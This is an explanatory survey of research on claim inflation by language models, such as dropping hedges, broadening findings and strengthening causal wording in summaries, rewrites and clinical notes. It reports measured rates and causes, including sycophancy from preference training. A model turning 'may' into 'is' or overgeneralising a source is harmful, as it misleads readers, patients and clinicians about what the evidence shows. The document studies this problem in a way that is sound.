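# How language models overstate claims to make an argument read more cleanly

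## What it means to strengthen a claim

Claim inflation means stating a claim more strongly than its evidence or source allows. People have long done it, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a model summarises a paper, rewords a report or argues a case from a pile of documents, it can drop a "may", widen a finding or present an open question as settled. The result often reads better than the original because the sentences are shorter and the argument has fewer places where a reader must stop and think.

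An invented example shows what can change. Suppose that a careful review article describes one study like this:

> Among 240 adults aged 50 to 65, the treatment was associated with a 12% lower rate of the illness over one year, and the authors argue that it may help prevent the illness.

The study was observational, with 120 adults who chose to take the treatment and 120 who did not. Over the year, 22 of the treated people fell ill, compared with 25 of the untreated people. The 12% is that difference of three people as a share of the 25 untreated people who fell ill. Five edits are enough to make the sentence read like an established medical fact.

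| Edit | The sentence after the edit |
|---|---|
| Attribution goes | Among 240 adults aged 50 to 65, the treatment was associated with a 12% lower rate of the illness over one year, and it may help prevent the illness. |
| Scope widens | The treatment is associated with a 12% lower rate of the illness, and it may help prevent the illness. |
| Causal force rises | The treatment lowers the rate of the illness by 12%, and it may help prevent the illness. |
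| Size grows | The treatment lowers the rate of the illness, and it may prevent the illness. |
| Certainty rises | The treatment prevents the illness. |

### Five ways to gain strength

When a sentence includes "the authors argue", readers know that somebody drew this conclusion and that somebody else might not have. Removing those words makes the writer vouch for the conclusion. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts source attribution among the markers of certainty, along with words like "may" and "suggest". But attribution is worth treating separately because it can disappear while the "may" stays, as it does in the table.

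Scope is the range of people, conditions, times and settings to which a claim applies. Widening it can remove a sample, an age range and a time limit all at once, leaving a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. A paper had found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight with their adolescent children and unhealthy dieting. The public version replaced fathers with "parents" and adolescent children with "kids". It also said that the conversations "could" cause the dieting, so the claim became broader and causal but less certain.

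A well-used scale of causal strength comes from *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). It has seven levels, and the upper five are "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases", from weakest to strongest. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people ranked "increases" as stronger than "can increase", and "can increase" as stronger than the rest, but did not consistently separate "might cause" from "linked" or "associated with".

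People tend to infer a cause even from the careful wording. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, showed people sentences such as "X is associated with a lower risk of Y", with nonsense medical words for X and Y, and asked which caused which. For lower risk, 94% of the answers named X as the cause. When a later version offered a third factor as the explanation, people still typically chose X. So even the original sentence about the treatment could mislead, and changing it to "lowers" confirms a guess that many readers had already made.

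Leaving out the size of an effect can also strengthen a claim, though this is easy to overlook. A 12% lower rate means three fewer cases in 120 people, and with numbers this small the data fit anything from about half the illness rate to one and a half times it. Without the figure and the word "help", a reader could imagine an effect like a vaccine's. Neither Sumner and colleagues nor Wührl and colleagues has a category for this change, so their rates of exaggeration leave it out.

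Expressed certainty is how sure a sentence sounds, regardless of what the writer believes or whether the claim is true. Writers lower it with a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "suggests" that marks a claim as tentative, and deleting the hedge raises it. Belem and colleagues use the term "certainty distortion" for a shift in expressed certainty, up or down, in a rewrite that should preserve meaning.

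Other researchers classify strengthening differently. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) lists exclusivity ("a treatment" becomes "the only treatment") alongside scope and certainty. Wührl and colleagues also rate sensationalism, or urgent or emotional language, which can increase without changing what the writer is committed to. Their data give some reason to keep the dimensions separate. Of roughly 800 pairs of a paper's finding and its public version, 146 showed an increase in both certainty and generality, only slightly more than expected if the two changes were independent.

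### Nearly true sentences

Any two neighbouring versions in the table look similar. "Lowers the rate of the illness by 12%" keeps the right number and direction. "May prevent" is hard to refute because it claims only a possibility. An editor who compares each draft only with the one before it will probably accept every edit, even though the last draft claims much more than the first.

A claim can be true and still overstate a study's evidence. A large trial could show next year that the treatment does prevent the illness. The final sentence would then be true, but it would still overstate this study's result, because a difference of three cases is too small to support it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used models to score more than 10,000 claims from machine-learning papers against the papers' own results. It treats overstatement as a matter of degree, scored from 0 to 1,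 and notes that overstated claims are rarely false outright.

A check that returns only "supported" or "unsupported" can miss differences between a claim and its source. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) asked four commercial systems for the quarterly revenue of a fictional company. The source supported all four answers in the simple sense, but one rounded the figure and another treated "revenue" as "total revenue", an assumption that the person asking might not share. There is more room for such differences when a model uses many sources. It can draw a conclusion that some of them support but that is stronger or broader than all of them together warrant. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this fault smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*.

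In the conceptual paper *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) uses "claim drift" for the whole shift from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger one it does not. Li recommends also stating the stronger claim and marking it as unsupported. For the treatment, a writer could say, "The study found slightly fewer cases among treated adults; it did not show that the treatment prevents the illness." Small edits cannot easily weaken the second half of that sentence, so someone would have to delete it to remove the warning.

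### What claim inflation is not

Strengthening a claim means overstating something in the source, while inventing one means adding something the source doesn't contain. If a rewrite of a review article added that a treatment works by calming inflammation, and the article never mentioned inflammation, that would be an invention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *Verifiable by Construction*. They had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quote. When a claim went beyond its quote, another model classified it as either overstating a point in the quote or adding a point missing from it. Of the 3,145 claims classified this way, 2,725 were additions and 420 were overstatements. Most of the overstatements were of strength, such as changing "may consider" to "should".

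Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that the models had been given and found full support for most of the additions, about 2,450; the models had attached too short a quote. A high count of "unsupported" claims can therefore mean inflation, fabrication or poor quoting, each of which needs a different fix. The count of 420 is also incomplete, because the scheme covers strength, scope and cause but not size of effect or lost attribution.

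Calibration is a separate matter. A model is well calibrated about its own answers if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for other confidence levels. A model could be well calibrated on medical questions and still drop the "may" from a claim when summarizing it. Confident wording also doesn't prove that the model had high internal confidence. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* measures the certainty of the words separately from the model's internal confidence as it generates them.

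Claim inflation is defined by comparing a text with the evidence behind it, so unlike lying, it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Among people, too, much of it may be innocent. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, suspected that much of the exaggeration in university press releases was unintentional. Researchers and press officers told them that one reason for writing about animal studies as if they were about humans was to avoid identifying animal research facilities. Inflation can be measured without settling the harder question of whether a language model can intend anything.

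### How often people do it

Any rate of overstatement by language models should be compared with a human rate. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases that twenty leading British universities issued in 2011 with the papers they described. Among releases about correlational studies, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Among releases about animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further than the paper in applying the result to humans. The corresponding shares of news stories were 39% and 47%. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories based on it did so too, compared with 18% when the release did not. A language model that summarises a news story may therefore start from a text that already overstates the paper's findings.

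Later counts vary. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found stronger causal claims in 21% of press releases from leading journals. The 2019 replication by Bratton and colleagues, which used university releases from 2014 and 2015, found overstatement rates of 27% for causal claims and 21% for inference to humans. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported that the rate of causal overstatement later fell. Wührl and colleagues compared findings in papers with the same findings in news stories. Certainty rose in 33% of pairs, generality in 42.5% and causal strength in 14%, but 28.5% of the news versions were narrower than the paper.

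Belem and colleagues summarize this literature as showing that around 30% of findings are inflated. That is a reasonable midpoint for rates from 14% to 47%, but it should not be treated as a constant. The studies count different things, and all of them measure inflation relative to the published paper. Papers also exaggerate, so the full gap between evidence and headline is probably larger.

### Raters, judges and kappa

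All these percentages depend on somebody deciding that one sentence is stronger than another, and people often disagree about that. Researchers report the disagreement with a statistic that allows for luck. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that two raters each call 20 of 100 rewrites inflated. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still agree on about 68. If they in fact agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha reads in much the same way, and it also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales.

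Agreement between raters varied widely across the human studies. Sumner and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.88 in 2014, with research assistants who followed a detailed protocol. Wührl and colleagues, who used crowdworkers with a degree in the field, got about 0.2 for both causality and generality. Their raters also judged the certainty of each text on its own, so noise in the ratings will make some pairs look as if they changed when they did not, and part of the 33% baseline may be noise. The more detailed protocol has a different drawback, which is that it counts a change from "associated with" to "might cause" as exaggeration, though ordinary readers barely notice the difference. Bratton and colleagues report that when Adams and colleagues stopped counting such changes, exaggeration rates fell, but exaggerated news was still associated with exaggerated press releases.

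Human rating is slow, so most recent work uses a large language model (LLM) as a judge to score or compare texts. Researchers check the judge's ratings against people's. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used reached kappas of 0.86 and 0.81 with two human raters on 70 cases, about as high as the raters' agreement with each other, although both raters had also co-written the paper. The 0-to-1 overstatement scores of James and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.62 against human ratings of 30 claims. This check is weaker evidence when people disagree with each other. Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, and the agreement between them had an alpha of only about 0.25. When agreement is that low, a judge can match the average opinion quite well even though any single verdict is doubtful.

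### How a language model gets its habits

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it picks up grammar, facts and how different kinds of writing sound. That text very likely includes science news, along with any exaggeration in it. A pretrained model continues a document but does not yet behave like an assistant.

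In preference training, which comes later, people compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the best one, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer that wins. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People cannot rate the millions of answers this training uses, so developers first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and use its scores to guide the training. The reward model can only reflect what the raters noticed. A rater who reads a smooth summary without the paper open cannot tell that a "may" is missing. Raters may also favour answers that agree with them, which is one cause of sycophancy, the habit of fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy.

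## When "may" becomes "is": changes of certainty in rewriting

Paraphrasing is a good test of whether a model changes the certainty of a claim, because a paraphrase should change only the wording. Belem and colleagues give an example from a chest X-ray report in which the radiologist noted extra empty space behind the breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to COPD. A doctor who saw only the paraphrase might treat a disease that the radiologist had merely raised as a possibility.

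### Comparing two texts

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text xₒ and a model's version of it xₘ, the change in certainty is

δ = c(xₘ) − c(xₒ)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the original. The distortion rate, CD, is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. It has an upward part, CD↑, where δ is above zero, and a downward part, CD↓, where δ is below zero:

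CD = CD↑ + CD↓

Suppose a model rewrites 100 sentences, making 30 more certain and 15 less certain. CD is then 45%, and the model raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it. CD doesn't measure how much each sentence's certainty changed.

Estimating δ by scoring each text separately and subtracting can miss strengthened claims. Belem and colleagues tested this method on scientific findings that they had strengthened or weakened. Existing scoring models detected the weakening but mostly missed the strengthening, because they had already scored many of the originals near the maximum. One model gave 0.997 to a sentence with "suggested the importance" and 0.999 to its stronger version, with "strongly support". A language model that scored texts one at a time had a similar problem, often giving both versions the same score.

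Comparing texts side by side worked much better. The researchers showed gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, two texts labelled only A and B and asked which sounded more certain. It identified the direction of the change in 99 of 100 weakened findings and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. In the main study, it chose one of five answers ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B".

The order of the texts can affect such a judge's verdict, and this one's reasoning tended to be more thorough for whichever text came second. The researchers therefore showed it every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts agreed in direction but differed in strength, they kept the weaker one. If the verdicts had opposite directions, they counted the pair as a tie. This happened for 7 to 18% of the science rewrites, depending on the model and task.

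Some noise remains. In 100 pairs meant to express equal certainty, an earlier version of the judge found nine increases and four decreases. A few of those pairs may really have differed, since the researchers often disagreed about them. Even so, a measured rate of 12 or 13% may be almost all noise, and the noise may be biased toward increases.

To check the judge against people, the team recruited 138 annotators and excluded nine for reasons such as failing an attention check. The other 129 each compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. Agreement among them was low (the alpha of about 0.25 mentioned earlier). The researchers then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each person's ratings followed the average of everyone else's. Tau is 1 when two sets of ratings put the items in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. People averaged 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47, so the judge is a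 better guide to the typical reader's impression than one randomly chosen reader, though 0.47 is still a moderate correlation.

### Results for single sentences

The science test used 397 single-sentence findings from published papers. Five models paraphrased each one and also rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist might. The medical test used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their hedges. The models paraphrased these and also simplified them for patients. The table gives the distortion rates that Belem and colleagues found, followed by the ratio of increases to decreases in certainty.

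| Model | Science paraphrase | News rewrite | X-ray paraphrase | X-ray simplification | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
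| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the science tasks, however, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama did each about equally often. On X-ray sentences, Llama weakened claims more often than it strengthened them, while gpt-5.4-nano strengthened claims three times as often as it weakened them.

A hedged sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose, so some increase is expected when models rewrite one. To account for this, the researchers ranked the original sentences by certainty and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. In the science tasks, every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain sentences, but the models lowered it in only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the sentences that already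 sounded confident. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in a finding about the effects of a single meal.

The 75% figure includes many slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only rewrites that the judge rated "clearly" more or less certain, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4.3 and 15.6%. Four of the five models still clearly increased certainty more often than they clearly decreased it. An older type of scoring model, trained on ratings from Wührl and colleagues, also gave lower rates for news rewriting, between 29 and 42%. So the tendency is fairly robust, but its size depends heavily on what counts as a change.

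The same judge also found a difference in certainty in 23.9% of journalists' news versions of these findings, about half the lowest rate for a model in that task. The comparison is loose because the journalists could draw on whole papers, had editors and space limits, and were not given the models' task of rewriting one sentence.

X-ray sentences changed less than scientific ones. The researchers suggest that models trained on many general scientific claims revert to familiar, firmer phrasings, whereas they have no prior information about a particular patient's lungs. The instructions may also have contributed. For the science paraphrases, the models had to avoid copying phrases from the source, which makes it harder to keep a word like "may". The X-ray paraphrase had no such rule, and the simplification prompt explicitly required models to preserve all clinical information.

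Larger models did somewhat better in some families. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It did not fall in the GPT-5.4 family, but the largest version shifted towards weakening claims, lowering certainty in 31% of its news rewrites and raising it in 15.1%. On X-ray paraphrases, the same model mostly raised certainty. A bias towards stronger wording is common in these results, but it depends on the model and the task. Developers have since released newer models.

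### Whole documents and hospital notes

Longer texts are harder to score because a rewrite can merge claims or drop them. Belem and colleagues had the judge match each claim in the original with its counterpart in the rewrite, then compare the two. They used 500 academic abstracts from 2020, which the models paraphrased or summarised in one sentence, and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports.

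The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the matched claims from abstracts. That is a smaller share than for single sentences, but the changes leaned much more towards greater certainty, with 3.1 to 11.3 increases for each decrease. For X-ray reports, the rate was only 2 to 5%, with 0.9 to 4.6 increases for each decrease.

These figures have weaker support than the sentence results. The researchers built 160 pairs with known changes in certainty to test the medical judge, but they also used those pairs to refine its instructions and had no independent human ratings. They did not test the judge for abstracts this way, and the imbalance is greatest in abstracts.

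In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found more frequent changes on a separate medical benchmark. They gave three models 1,200 excerpts and reports from hospital records and asked for either a handover summary for another clinician or a version for the patient. A rule-based program had marked 9,184 conditions in the records, along with the words that showed how sure the doctor was, such as "likely", "possible" or "cannot exclude". The models left out many of the conditions. When they mentioned one, they kept its original level of certainty only 34 to 46% of the time. They stated 38 to 45% of the conditions with no marker of doubt and made 1 to 2% more tentative.

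About a third of the marked conditions were plain negations such as "no pneumonia", so these rates cover more than hedges. The program also made mistakes; two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample correct. Still, the imbalance is larger than any Belem and colleagues found for single X-ray sentences. With all three models, versions written for patients did worse than handover summaries, and patients are the readers least able to check them.

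### Repeated paraphrasing

People often pass text through a model more than once. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested chains of translation between languages and found that small changes in wording and fact can add up until the text is very different from the original. Belem and colleagues ran a similar test for certainty. Each model paraphrased a sentence, then its own paraphrase, and so on for five rounds, and the judge compared every version with the original.

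For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. For X-ray sentences, the share with raised certainty kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these sentences after one round and 40% after five. Across models, the share grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first round and the fifth. The share with lowered certainty hardly changed and stayed below 15% for every model except Llama.

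One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). Later versions said the effusions "may be present", then that they "are present". In the two models that the researchers traced sentence by sentence, X-ray sentences that had become more certain than the original rarely went back, while those that had become less certain were more likely to switch to being more certain.

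Radiologists hedge a great deal, which the researchers consider one possible reason for the difference between the two fields. The X-ray texts had 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, against 1.54 in the scientific findings, so a model had more hedges left to weaken after the first round. Part of that gap comes from the sampling, because the researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences because they contained hedges. It is unknown whether a chain of people would do any better, since earlier studies of human retelling did not test this kind of repeated rewriting.

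### Settings and instructions

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and choosing one. Developers usually let it choose partly at random among the likely words, which makes the output more varied. Greedy decoding makes it always choose the most probable word. If models drop hedges because of random choices, they should drop fewer under greedy decoding.

Belem and colleagues found that reducing randomness in the models' output increased distortion in the science tasks by 9 to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the extra changes made claims more certain. A model's most probable wording therefore tends to be more certain than the source, and randomness sometimes preserves a hedge. By contrast, earlier work on other kinds of distortion had suggested that less randomness makes text more faithful.

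The researchers also added three instructions to the science tasks, cumulatively: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9% for news rewrites. The first two instructions reduced errors in both directions but did not remove the upward bias. Only the third brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance.

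With the instruction, increases in certainty fell from 26.7 to 19.4% of the paraphrases, while decreases fell only from about 24 to 21%. On average, the paraphrases were about as certain as their sources. But readers usually see one sentence at a time, and adding "may" to one sentence doesn't correct another that has lost it. The instruction seems to make models more cautious in general. To preserve certainty in each sentence, a model would have to compare that sentence with its source, which the prompt doesn't make it do. Belem and colleagues suggest adding this comparison as a separate step, or training models on rewrites that keep the original certainty. Noise from the judge probably explains some of the roughly 40% of paraphrases that still changed in certainty, but is unlikely to explain most of them.

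Du and colleagues found a similar limit with hospital records. They told the models to use only the source and not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. This helped in every case, though more with summaries than with versions written for patients. But even in the best case, only 62.5% of the mentioned conditions kept their original level of certainty.

### Requests to polish or revise

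In a preliminary test, *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models carefully hedged paragraphs and asked them to make the text "more polished and compelling" for a leading journal. The test counted a revision as going beyond the evidence if it added numbers, used more promotional words or had fewer hedges, and all 45 revisions met that standard. It is easy to meet, since one added "significantly" might be enough, and the paragraphs were synthetic. Still, the result shows how readily models strengthen claims in response to an everyday request for better style. An explicit instruction to stay within the evidence reduced the problem substantially but did not remove it.

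Rewriting by language models may already be removing hedges from published papers. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models became common writing tools. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" stayed level. The drop could also come from a change in fashion or in what reviewers reward, and word counts can't show which of these caused it.

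Rewriting can change more than certainty. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and three language models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the models the same drafts and feedback. The students made small changes of many different kinds, while the models made larger changes that shifted the essays in a common direction.

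A student wrote in a draft that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When asked to revise the draft for grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps", which made the conclusion more certain. It also reversed the student's reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

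That example is worse than the average grammar edit. When the models had only the grammar instruction, the essays' meaning changed about a third as much as when the models also had the expert's feedback, which often asked for changes of substance. The researchers also found large shifts under what they call minimal edits, but the prompt told the models to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, so a model that rewrote the essay was following its instructions.

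Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who had access to a model, about half relied on it heavily. The share of neutral essays among these heavy users was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote without a model, so a model's help can weaken an essay's overall position. The study did not measure expressed certainty, which is different from stance because a neutral essay can still state each of its points with full confidence.

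### What clinicians change

Experts' corrections can also reveal overstatement. Some clinics now use software that drafts a medical note from the audio of an appointment, and the clinician edits the draft before signing it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of such drafts with the final notes from the University of California's health system.

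In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. By the researchers' scoring, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. The most common single swap was from "likely" to "possibly", made 71 times. The overall tendency was the same for drafts from both software vendors. Dermatologists shifted notes furthest towards doubt on average, while endocrinologists tended to make notes more certain.

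The evidence that experts were repairing overconfident drafts is weaker than the counts suggest. Nearly 90% of the sections had no edit that touched a hedge. In the sections with any hedging, clinicians' rewording lengthened passages from about 13 words to 20 on average, and by these figures hedging terms fell slightly, from about 5.5 to 5.3 per 100 words. The researchers' list of 536 terms, which includes "or" and "if", has 386 that signal doubt and only 46 that signal confidence, so almost any longer text will score as less certain.

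Direct swaps such as "likely" to "possibly" avoid this problem, but there are few of them, and they may not correct an overstatement. A clinician may know something that nobody said during the appointment, and some clinicians told interviewers in earlier research that they hedge partly for legal protection. Zhou and colleagues compared the drafts only with the final notes, not with the conversations, so they could not show that a draft overstated what was said.

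### Possible causes

Shortening seems to explain only part of the rise in certainty. Hedges take up words, so a model may drop them when it shortens a sentence, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer. But news rewriting still raised certainty more than paraphrasing did after they allowed for length and similarity of meaning. Even when news rewrites were within one word of the original's length, several models raised certainty in about 45 to 55% of them.

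Another possible explanation is that models strengthen the claims they agree with. The study asked each model whether it supported or opposed the scientific findings and how sure it was, then compared the answers with the changes of certainty in its rewrites. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to explain much.

Models seem to drop hedges when asked to write clearly, even though they can often recognise them. Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash short passages from hospital records and asked it to classify how certain each one was. It chose the right one of five levels 78.4% of the time, although it had the most trouble with "possible". But when the same model rewrote records for patients, it kept the right level for only 39% of the conditions it mentioned.

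The idea that models have learned the habits of a genre, such as the firm style of much science journalism, fits more of the evidence. In one original finding, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can help amputation wounds regenerate. When asked for a news version, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 all wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this. Gpt-5.4-nano, which had the lowest distortion in this task, kept "provide evidence". Genre cannot be the whole explanation, because certainty also rose in plain paraphrases of scientific findings and X-ray sentences.

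Preference training is the remaining possible cause. Raters may prefer a decisive sentence to a careful one, and earlier research on question answering suggests that they do. Belem and colleagues did not test whether preference training makes models drop hedges when rewriting. One could test this by having a model rewrite the same sentences before and after that training and comparing how many hedges it keeps.

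## When a finding is made broader than the study

A model can keep every hedge in a sentence and still overstate the finding by applying it to more people, times or settings than the study covered. "The drug may have helped the adults in this trial" and "The drug may help adults" sound equally tentative, but the second is about adults in general.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested how often models broaden findings when they summarise research. They looked for three kinds of change, and the table gives a shortened example of each from their data.

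| Change | Original abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense becomes present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | The results suggest that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| A particular group disappears | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did. | The study suggests that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. (LLaMA 3.3) |
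| Description becomes recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators". | The findings suggest that these communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs". (Claude 2) |

The past tense ties a result to the people in the study, while the present tense implies that it holds in general. The enoxaparin summary also drops the osteoarthritis and the 90 days, so it reads as a claim about anyone who has the operation. A recommendation goes beyond a description because the researchers may have chosen not to make one for lack of evidence. All three summaries use "suggest" or "suggests" and the original passages do not, so a check that only counted hedges would rate the summaries as more cautious than their sources.

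### The test of ten models

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, four widely used in early 2024 and six added in March 2025. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of full medical articles.

Two people coded the texts. They called a text "generalised" if any of its conclusions was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action, and "restricted" otherwise. A third person, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them, and the kappas ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Agreement was probably this high because the coders only had to recognise certain wording, not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

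The researchers calculated each model's rate of overgeneralisation by subtracting the share of abstracts with a generalised conclusion from the share of summaries with one. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, a rise of 45 percentage points. The table shows the rise for each model on the medical abstracts under up to three prompts: a plain request for a summary, one with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

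| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The 26 to 73% range in Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract covers DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Nearly all the changes were from restricted to generalised claims. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o turned 48 restricted abstracts into generalised summaries and did the reverse for three. The older models most often changed a quantified statement to a generic one. None of those models added a recommendation to more than 10 of 200 summaries under any prompt.

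The Claude models stayed closest to the originals. Neither they nor GPT-3.5 Turbo differed significantly from the abstracts, but with only 100 abstracts, this is weak reassurance about the newer Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise of 20 points was not statistically significant, while ChatGPT-4.5's rise of 21 points met the usual threshold but not the stricter one the researchers had set for this analysis.

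Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tended to do worse, but their figures only partly support this. The LLaMA rate more than doubled from one version to the next, and the Claude rate rose with each version. But ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, and so did DeepSeek with the plain request. The researchers suspect that preference training rewards broad, confident answers. As support, they note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, broadened findings less than the other new non-Claude models. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways.

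### Nearly five times the odds

Peters and Chin-Yee could compare models with people on the 100 full articles because experts had already summarised them for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion compared with the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a share p of summaries has a generalised conclusion, then

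odds = p / (1 − p)

and the odds ratio is the models' odds divided by the human writers' odds. Suppose that 30% of the human summaries have a generalised conclusion. Their odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08 for the models, which means 68% of their summaries. In this example the models are a little over twice as likely as people to generalise, even though the odds ratio is nearly five.

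The single figure also leaves out how widely the results varied. The paper's regression results imply odds ratios ranging from about 2 for one batch of GPT-4 Turbo summaries to 29 for DeepSeek, with ChatGPT-4o at 17. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

The paper restated its odds ratio as "almost 5 times as likely", and coverage of the study exaggerated the findings further. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* described the 73% as the share of cases in which models "produce inaccurate conclusions", although the researchers had measured breadth, not accuracy. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the fivefold gap to Llama, which the researchers had not compared with human writers.

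### Prompts that ask for accuracy

Asking for accuracy made most models overgeneralise more. Across the abstracts, the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its rate fell from 11 to 4 points. The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall.

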